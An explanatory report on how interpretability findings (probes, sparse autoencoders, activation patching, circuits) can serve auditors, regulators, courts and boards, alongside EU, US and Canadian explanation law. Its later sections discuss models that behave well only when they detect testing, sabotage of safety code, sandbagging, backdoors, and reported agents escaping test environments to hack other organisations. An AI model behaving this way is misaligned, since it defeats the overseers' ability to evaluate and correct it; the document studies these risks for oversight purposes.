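# Interpretability evidence for auditors, regulators and other non-specialist overseers

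## Who the overseers are and what a measurement inside a model looks like

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the computation inside a trained model to explain what the model does. It is needed because nobody writes the rules that a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents) follows. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

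That leaves two ways to learn about a finished model. Behavioural evidence comes from its outputs and actions, as recorded in test results, incident logs and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Mechanistic evidence comes from measuring or altering the model's internal computation. For years mechanistic evidence circulated mainly among the researchers who produced it. It is now starting to reach overseers, meaning people or bodies that must judge an AI system without being interpretability specialists. They must act on this evidence but usually lack the training to check it.

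### Four overseers and what each must decide

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims and compare the companies' systems and practices with relevant standards. The auditors would have secure access to non-public material, including model internals. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. The paper describes the lowest level as the peak of current practice and the top two as infeasible for now. An auditor who cites a measurement from inside a model today will therefore often be citing one that the company made or helped to make.

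A regulator decides whether to open a case, and later whether to fine a company or restrict a model. The European Commission now faces the first of these decisions. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission asked both companies for details in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it was still assessing the replies in early December, that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, and that fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. Incidents like these create a demand for evidence from inside the model. Lindsey (2026), writing from Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

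Before any of that, a judge must decide the narrower question of whether the expert may testify about the measurement at all. This depends on whether the method is sound enough for the court to hear the testimony, and the judge doesn't have to agree with the witness to allow it.

A company board decides whether to approve a release. Brundage's group proposes sending boards the full, unredacted audit report and giving the public a summary, so directors may see more detail than almost anyone outside the technical staff. Seeing that detail does not mean they can evaluate it. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits in general do not guarantee accountability, because they produce information that recipients must then work to understand and apply.

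### What activations are

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these lists, one layer after another. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a prediction of the next token. The intermediate lists are called activations.

*A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), written for policymakers by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), compares each list of numbers to an arrow. The arrow's direction represents a meaning, such as sarcasm, and its length represents how strongly that meaning is present. The arrows for "weapon" and "gun" are closer together than those for "gun" and "France". A real activation blends many meanings.

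Anyone who holds the model's weights can record activations exactly, but the recordings contain a huge quantity of numbers with no labels to explain them. A model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per layer for each token would produce 150 million numbers while processing a 500-token page. Examining the numbers one at a time doesn't help much, since single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. (Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.) Researchers have therefore built tools that condense the numbers.

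### The tools and what they return

To build a probe, a researcher collects examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest answers, and records the model's activations on each. The researcher then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. The probe returns a score for any new input. It can only detect properties that someone thought to look for and could define well enough to label.

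With features, researchers find the directions first and then work out which concepts they correspond to. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a very large dictionary. For each token, it returns a number for how active each direction is. A person or another language model then reads the passages where a direction is most active and writes a label for it. In Anthropic's best-known example, one direction was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, including indirect descriptions and passages in other languages.

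A circuit is a subset of the model's components that seems to carry out one behaviour. Researchers pick a narrow task, such as completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". They search for the components that matter to the task and try to describe what each one does. The result is a wiring diagram for the task, although different search methods can produce different diagrams. Sharkey and colleagues report from earlier work that a diagram may also describe average behaviour well but individual cases badly. This matters to a judge because a lawsuit often concerns a single output.

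The remaining two numerical tools intervene on the model. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another and gives a score for how much of the behaviour transferred with them. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations as the model runs, which changes the text it produces. When researchers boosted the Golden Gate direction, the model talked about the bridge whatever the topic of the prompt.

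Text explanations are the newest of these tools and the easiest to read. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. One turns an activation into a short passage of English for the overseer to read, and the other rebuilds the activation from that passage. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts this with older tools, whose outputs trained researchers must interpret carefully. But an overseer who can read a passage cannot necessarily check it, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) states that the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations.

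### Correlational and causal findings

The finding that a probe can predict X from a model's activations is correlational, in the same way that a barometer reading predicts rain without causing it. Researchers show a causal link when they change X inside the model and the output changes as a result.

Sharkey and colleagues explain that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. For instance, a loan-advice model's activations might contain information about a user's age that plays no part in its advice. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses about which components matter, then confirming those hypotheses by intervening. A feature's label is also a hypothesis at first, since it is based on the passages that activate the feature. The steering test provided stronger evidence for the Golden Gate label.

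Overseers do not always need causal findings. For an alarm, a correlation that holds up in deployment may be enough. The same review makes this case for deception. It may be hard to separate a feature that is active when the model recognises deception from a mechanism that produces deception, but a detector that flags both will still help to catch the model deceiving. If somebody asks why a model refused a loan or attacked a server, however, a correlation is only a place to start looking.

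### How the patching score works

Activation patching is the standard causal test, and its arithmetic is simple enough to follow without training. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. The clean run. The prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the right answer is "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations.
2. The corrupted run. The prompt becomes "The Colosseum is in", which favours "Rome".
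3. The patched run. The Colosseum prompt goes in again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activations with those saved from the clean run.

In each run the researcher measures how far the model favours "Paris" over "Rome". The usual measure is the logit difference, $LD$. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token before it converts scores to probabilities, and $LD$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Then:

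$$\text{patching score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In an invented example, the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The score is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so restoring that one component closed three quarters of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. A score of 0 would mean that the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 would mean that it fully restored the clean behaviour. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that scores can also fall outside this range.

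The score of 0.75 was calculated from logits, and probabilities would give a different score. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the same three runs would give "Paris" probabilities of about 98%, 12% and 92%, and the formula would then give 0.93. Both scores are correct, but researchers tend to prefer logits. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, uses the same formula with logits, on the grounds that they vary more smoothly from one patch to the next. An overseer can learn little from a score of 0.93 without knowing whether it was calculated from logits or probabilities.

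Overlooking the direction of the patch is a bigger mistake. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two experiments. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, and neither result implies the other.

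Suppose a behaviour requires components A and B together. Restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, so A scores 0 on the sufficiency test even though the behaviour cannot happen without it. If instead either component is enough, disabling A alone changes nothing, because B still produces the behaviour. A component may therefore have been producing a behaviour even if disabling it has no effect. Real models contain such backups. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

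A patching result also covers only the difference between the two prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching will identify components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It will miss the part of the computation that determines that the answer should be a country, because that part is the same in both runs. Causal evidence about mechanism is stronger than correlational evidence, but its scope can be very narrow.

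### From measurement to decision

Several steps separate a measurement, such as a patching score or a list of activations, from an overseer's decision, and at each step someone adds something that was not in the previous one. The table follows an invented case in which a developer has trained a probe on examples of honest and dishonest answers and runs it on a customer-service model.

| Link | In the invented case | What somebody adds |
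|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Activations from one middle layer over 1,000 conversations | The choice of conversations, layer and tokens |
| Technical finding | The probe's score passes 0.9 in 60 conversations | The probe's training examples and the threshold |
| Label in words | "Deception" | The everyday meaning of the word |
| Claim about the model | "The model deceives customers in 6% of conversations" | A cause, and an extension to conversations nobody measured |
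| Decision | The board postpones the release | A standard of acceptable risk, and a view of what each kind of mistake would cost |

A competent outsider with access to the model could rerun the first two rows and get the same numbers. Rerunning the third would not show that "deception" is the right word for what the probe detects, and existing evidence gives reason to doubt such labels. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which human annotators gave dramatically different meanings to the same directions depending on which data set supplied the example passages. ARI describes a feature that researchers labelled "word starts with the letter S". It was active on "stream", "send" and "store", but very often inactive on "short". If a feature labelled "deception" had similar gaps, an auditor who took its inactivity as evidence that the model was not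 lying could miss a whole category of lies.

The step from label to claim adds the most to what was measured. In some of the invented case's 60 conversations, a *customer* might be describing a scam that the model recognises. "The model deceives customers" also suggests intent, which probe scores don't measure. The 6% figure applies only to those 1,000 conversations with that version of the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and they want findings to state the conditions under which they are valid.

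At the last link, someone has to turn a graded result into a yes or a no, and scientific evidence cannot set the standard for doing so. A board may reasonably postpone a release on evidence that a court would refuse to hear, since a few weeks' delay does less harm than a wrongful judgment. An overseer can work backwards from the written claim to the measurement, asking at each link who added to the claim and on what grounds.

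### Four views of what overseers should do with it

People who have considered the problem disagree about whether overseers should be travelling along this chain in the first place.

One view is that an overseer needs to know only which factors counted in a decision and what rule applied, much as with a human official, and can leave the mechanism alone. Others think oversight needs evidence from inside the model. Sharkey and colleagues hold that tests of inputs and outputs may not reveal every dangerous behaviour, and Lindsey thinks this worry is growing as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A more cautious position treats internal findings as leads that can direct an investigation but need confirmation by other methods, which is roughly how Anthropic describes its own use of NLA explanations. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability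 Auditable* that standards must come first, because until the field has an agreed way to audit its own experiments, outsiders cannot tell which of two credible and conflicting findings to trust.

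## What the law asks to be explained, and the case for reasons over mechanisms

Current law largely fits the view that overseers need reasons rather than mechanisms, at least where a decision concerns one person. Its requirements depend on who receives the explanation. An applicant rejected by a bank can demand reasons, the bank's staff must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, and an authority can demand documents or access to the model. None of the main provisions requires probes, circuit analysis or any other mechanistic method, or sets a minimum score for how closely an explanation must match the model's computation (a fidelity threshold).

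### What the affected person can demand

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. If a company relies on a contract or consent to make such a decision, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars argued for years over whether that amounted to a right to an explanation.

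The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that it does. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that implied very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should give her its formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

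The Court of Justice took a different view, holding that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Vienna court could, however, accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The complexity of the system did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The agency also had to explain the difference between the score it had sent her and the score that led to the refusal.

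A circuit diagram would probably fail for the same reason as the formula, even though the judgment refers at one point to the functioning of "the mechanism involved", which sounds like a request for evidence from inside the model. The word "actually" is harder to satisfy, because it requires an explanation to be true of the decision as well as readable. The Court did not say how accurate the explanation must be.

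Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, but the Court ruled that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then decides how much the person may see, so a judge may see the full formula while the applicant gets a summary.

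Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people affected by "high-risk" systems to obtain an explanation from the deployer, the organisation using the system. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies even when an employee makes the final decision based on the system's output, a situation the GDPR may not cover. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already gives the same right.

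It is harder to say when the right begins. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed much of the Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended text. The delay covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not the chapter containing Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. A credit model becomes high-risk in law only on 2 December 2027. Article 111 also exempts operators of systems already on the market by then, unless the design later changes significantly. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today would therefore probably have a weak case, and an applicant rejected in 2028 by an old, unaltered model might have none. The GDPR right does not depend on any of these dates.

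American lenders have a narrower, much older duty. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons in an adverse-action notice. Telling applicants that they missed the qualifying score is not sufficient. But the official commentary does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. It also allows more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants. These methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

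The notice duty appears to have survived the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) amendments to Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The abstract of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists changes on disparate impact (neutral rules that hurt one group more than others), discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but does not mention notices. According to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, an earlier CFPB circular held lenders responsible for the notices even when a third party supplied the model. That circular was guidance, and the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

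### What deployers and authorities receive

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", any capacity the system has to explain its output.

Article 14(4)(c) is the provision closest to interpretability research. It requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". A sparse autoencoder could be such a tool, but so could a chart of how much each input contributed to the output, or a page of worked examples. The Act contains no test of whether someone has interpreted an output correctly.

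National authorities can obtain a technical file. Annex IV, point 2(b), requires it to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and what the system is "designed to optimise for". Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need to interpret the outputs. A provider could supply all of this truthfully without recording any activations, because it concerns what the developer intended and built. That may be nearly everything there is to know about a conventional credit score, but it is much less of what there is to know about a large language model, because nobody designed the model's mechanisms.

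The Act doesn't set a minimum figure even for accuracy, which has well-established measures. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" and leaves the provider to declare what it achieved. Providers of credit-scoring systems also assess their own conformity with the Act, so an authority may not open the file unless something has gone wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new starting dates for these duties: 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

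Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, come under a separate part of the Act, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026. The Commission can request documents under Article 91. If those are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It may request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That is probably broad enough to include activations, although the article does not mention them. Refusing access can bring a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

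Article 93 allows the Commission to order mitigation measures when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", and to restrict or recall a model. The Act does not specify what a measurement must show before a concern counts as substantiated. The Commission would have to decide this itself if it opened cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies might rely on Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

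Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the law. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks commit to state-of-the-art evaluations, such as question sets, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people to do harm. They may add interpretability work, but the code does not prescribe a particular method for it.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers can choose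 their own assessment methods, but the statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that presented a weak probe result as proof of safety could therefore have a legal problem.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors worry about models mainly because a bad one can lose the bank money or lead it to break the law. On 17 April 2026 three US agencies, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced the guidance that had governed bank models since 2011. The old guidance centred on "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people independent of the model's developers. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance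 for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

The FDIC says of the new guidance that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Supervisors can still criticize a bank when its insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law (KPMG, 2026). The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). Examiners therefore have no model-risk guidance for the systems that mechanistic interpretability mostly studies. In April the agencies were planning to request information about these systems.

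Guideline E-23 from Canada's supervisor, OSFI, covers AI and machine-learning models at banks and insurers, with closer scrutiny for riskier models. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. Institutions should consider explainability, among other things, but OSFI does not prescribe a technique.

| Provision | Who receives the information | Closest it comes to the model's workings | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
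| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Affected person | The "logic involved" | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | "Main elements of the decision" | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in effect |
| Regulation B notices (US) | Refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | Already in force |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployer and human overseer | "Interpretation tools and methods available" | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
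| AI Act, Annex IV | National authority | "General logic" of system and algorithms | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | European Commission | Access by "appropriate technical means" | 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Public and state authorities | Summaries of risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
| US model-risk guidance | Bank supervisors | No enforceable standard; generative AI excluded | 17 April 2026 |
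| OSFI Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Bank and insurance supervisor | Explainability as one consideration | 1 May 2027 |

### One refused loan, explained twice

There is a good argument that legislators were right to leave out mechanisms for decisions like CK's, even if they did so by oversight. A loan application shows why.

In this invented case, a bank uses a language model to score written applications and approves any that reach 0.50. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and debts of €12,000 scores 0.42, so the bank refuses the application and has to explain why.

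Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a way to do this in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. The bank looks for the smallest change to the application that would have produced a different decision. Write $x$ for the real application, $x'$ for an altered one, $f$ for the model's score and $y'$ for the score the applicant needed. The search looks for the $x'$ that minimises

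$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term penalises altered applications whose score is far from the target, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The other term, $d$, is the distance between the original and altered applications. Since a euro of debt and a year of age are not comparable, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the item's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies between people.

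Suppose the applicant would have reached 0.50 with debts of €7,000, or with an income of €42,000. If debts typically vary by €4,000 and incomes by €8,000, the first change has a distance of 5,000 / 4,000 = 1.25 and the second 12,000 / 8,000 = 1.5. The search picks the change in debts because its distance is smaller, and the bank can write: "You owe €12,000. If you had owed €7,000, we would have approved the loan." An American notice might give the reason as "excessive obligations in relation to income", with no figures.

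Now take the circuit-level account. An analyst saves the model's activations on the €7,000 version and patches them into its run on the real application. Restoring 60 components, mostly in the early layers, closes 80% of the gap between refusal and approval. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, turned circuits into statements of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV, to test whether different analysts would file the same one. Mahale's statements record which band of layers dominates, how large the circuit is and which part of the input matters most. (The circuits came from a name-completion task on a small model, GPT-2 small, and not from loans.) In that format, the bank's account would be roughly:

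"The refusal depends mainly on early layers. The computation is spread across many components. The debt figure is the most influential part of the application."

The first two sentences don't help the applicant contest the decision, correct an error or apply again. The third is useful, but the counterfactual had already supplied that information, and the analyst needed the €7,000 version to run the patching experiment.

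The counterfactual is also easier to check. A regulator can feed the altered application into the same version of the model and see whether it passes, without understanding the model's internals. The bank doesn't have to reveal how the model works, which avoids much of the dispute over trade secrets. In CK's case, too, the Vienna court found the mismatch by comparing the explanation with the outcome, which didn't require anyone to study the agency's software.

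Counterfactuals still aren't neutral, because several explanations can be true at once and whoever chooses the distance measure influences which one the applicant receives. If incomes typically varied by €10,000 instead of €8,000, the income change would have a distance of 1.2 and would replace debt as the stated reason, even though the model and the applicant were the same. A lender could choose a measure that steers explanations away from an embarrassing factor. Wachter and colleagues suggest that giving several counterfactuals may be more useful than giving only the closest.

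They also concede that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias. That evidence has to come from outcomes across many applicants, such as refusal and default rates by group, and collecting it does not require access to activations either. Having the evidence does not ensure that anyone acts on it. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the CFPB's new rule severely weakens the agency's fair-lending enforcement.

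### Rudin's case for models that need no explaining

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would reject both of the bank's explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that the bank should have used a model that people can read directly instead, such as a short list of rules or a table of points.

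Rudin's main objection to explaining a black box afterwards is that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and an overseer looking at a single refusal can't tell whether it is one of those cases. The objection also applies to mechanistic evidence, since a circuit that closes 80% of a gap leaves out whatever accounts for the other 20%.

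Rudin argues that black-box models, usually defended as more accurate, are often no more accurate than interpretable ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as income, debts and payment history. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to predict reoffending and that may draw on more than 130 factors. A list of three rules using only age, sex and number of prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately on data from Florida. There is reason to expect such results more generally, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well.

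If the bank used a points table, the debts might take 30 points off the applicant's score, leaving her 12 below the pass mark. This calculation would be both the reason for the refusal and the mechanism. She or a regulator could check the sum.

Rudin therefore only partly supports the view that overseers can ignore mechanisms. Rudin wants the mechanism open to inspection, and achieves this by choosing a simple one. Rudin also doubts that counterfactuals are enough. The best counterfactual for an applicant is the change that would be easiest for her, and the bank doesn't know which change that is. Paying off €5,000 may be impossible for someone who could easily add a second earner to the application. A full points table would let the applicant work out her own best option, while a counterfactual gives her the one that the bank's distance measure selected.

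The two approaches share the strong claim that overseers can hold decision-makers to account for credit, benefits and similar decisions without any research into neural networks. This seems to me correct in most cases, and the burden should be on a lender to show why a points table would not be adequate.

### Where reasons and outcomes fall short

The argument depends on having a simple substitute or a well-defined change to test, and often neither is available for large language models. This matters when the task itself needs a language model, such as drafting a contract or repairing a server, which a points table can't do. A bank that scores loans with a language model can't use this as an excuse, since a simpler model would probably do the job.

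Counterfactuals also become harder to define. An application form has a few dozen fields, and "€5,000 less debt" is a clear change to one of them. An agent may have read thousands of pages of code and messages before attacking another organisation's server. Investigators can delete a sentence from that material and run the agent again, but there is no agreed way to decide which change is the smallest. The agent may also behave differently on two runs with the same input. Asking it for its reasons produces another output, which may not describe the process "actually applied".

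Some legal duties concern what a model might do in situations nobody has yet observed, rather than a decision about a person. Examples are the Commission's investigations of systemic risk under Article 92 and developers' assessments of catastrophic risk under SB 53. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that testing a model from the outside (black-box testing) cannot settle what it might do. They doubt that such tests can find every backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), or that anyone can credibly rule out deceptive capabilities without understanding how a model makes decisions. They conclude that interpretability is necessary to establish alignment fully, because alignment concerns what a model optimises for.

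That argument is about what would be needed, which current tools may not supply. Orgad and colleagues themselves complain that a developer debugging a failure needs something more specific than "layers 7 and 9 interact together". They also expect policymakers to rely on system-level summaries of fairness or compliance, which are close to what Annex IV already requires.

Behavioural evidence will be enough for some of these duties too. Logs may prove that a model disabled its monitoring, for example, and SB 53's reporting duty applies even if nobody has yet explained the mechanism. Behavioural evidence is harder to rely on before a release, when a board or regulator wants to know whether a model that behaved well in every test would also behave well elsewhere.

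## The case that oversight needs evidence from inside the model

"This model has no hidden objective" is an absence claim, meaning a claim that a model lacks some property. The case for evidence from inside the model starts from the fact that good behaviour cannot establish such a claim. So far, the tools for examining a model's internals mostly cannot establish one either.

### Why a clean record is not enough

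Take two invented models. The first has no hidden objective. The second slips flaws into its developer's safety code, but only when nothing suggests a test. The argument then goes like this:

1. The developer tests both models in 10,000 situations. The second model picks up on the testing every time, so both behave well throughout.
2. Nothing in the two records distinguishes the models.
3. Any rule that turns a record into a verdict must therefore give both models the same verdict.
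4. A rule that clears the first model also clears the second, so a clean record does not show that a model has no hidden objective.

Another 10,000 tests of the same kind would not help, because the second model would pass those too.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem. Let $\theta$ be a complete account of how a model would behave in every situation, and let $D$ be any record that a set of tests could produce. If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ match in every situation the tests contain, then

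$$P_{\theta}(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad \text{for every } D$$

The theorem assumes that the tests cover a finite number of situations, that models can adjust their behaviour to cues that accompany testing, and that at least one pair of models behaves alike in the tests and differently elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, so the proof is short. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional. An overseer can learn from it what the tests can't exclude, but not how likely that is.

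The second model doesn't have to be scheming. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent crosses a grid containing deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the real ones do. An agent that takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a shortcut when it doesn't will pass every test. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to follow its rules when a prompt announced an evaluation and break them when an equivalent prompt did not. This experiment proves that such models can exist, but it doesn't measure how often they arise by accident.

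Some evidence suggests that ordinary models respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which the non-profit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. Models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes included a statement that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

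An obvious response is to make tests look like real use. Santos-Grueiro's mathematics supports this up to a point. Let $I$ be the information that a model's surroundings give it about whether it is in a test, and $V$ the largest possible difference between the probability of an action in tests and in deployment. Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

If $I$ is 0.02 nats (a perfect giveaway measures about 0.69), behaviour can differ by at most 20 percentage points. Cutting $I$ to 0.0002 lowers the limit to 2 points. A 2-point limit would be reassuring for a customer-service bot's tone but not for sabotage, because a model that sabotaged one task in a hundred would still be within it.

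### What behaviour can still establish

Behavioural evidence can show that something is present without evidence from inside the model. If a model writes a working exploit once, it can write exploits, whether or not anyone finds the circuit responsible. Similarly, if a model refuses one group more often than another, the difference in refusal rates is the bias being measured. Behavioural evidence can also refute a claim that something is absent. For example, one clear act of sabotage disproves the claim that a model would never commit sabotage.

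In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) rate behavioural evidence as sufficient for showing that a capability is present and for showing limits on bias or robustness, and they rate internal evidence as unnecessary for both. But they rate behavioural evidence as insufficient for showing the absence of hidden objectives or deception. Their preferred example of a well-scoped scheme is Singapore's AI Verify, a toolkit that tests systems against measures set in advance.

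*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends behavioural testing more broadly. It argues that every audit needs at least the ability to query the system, because the answers are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. This is hard to dispute as a minimum requirement, but the guarantee fails if a model can recognise a test.

Some absence claims look like capability claims, such as "This model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon." A low score on a test of that ability might mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it is sandbagging (hiding what it can do). So the argument also covers many of the dangerous-capability tests that developers use to decide on safeguards.

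### How much access an auditor needs

The argument that auditors need more than query access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper points out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions, and that auditors who can only query must guess which inputs matter. Auditors who have the model's weights can search for failures more efficiently, examine internal representations, and fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to bring out dormant abilities.

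Casper and colleagues distinguished kinds of access, which Seth and Sankarapu later put in a single order from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of access | What the auditor can use | Rank in Seth and Sankarapu |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | 1, as "behavioural" |
| Outside-the-box | Information about development, such as code, documents, training data and internal test results | 2, limited to documentation |
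| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as activations | 3 |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the model, without being able to copy its weights | Not listed |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning | 4, with training data added |
| State-embedded | Privileged access under a state's legal powers | 5, not in Casper and colleagues |

Seth and Sankarapu credit this order to Casper's group, but the original does not rank every kind of access on one scale. It treats outside-the-box access as a separate kind, which an auditor can have in full without any access to the model itself. Seth and Sankarapu's version combines training data with weights, which makes it harder to tell which of the two helped an audit succeed.

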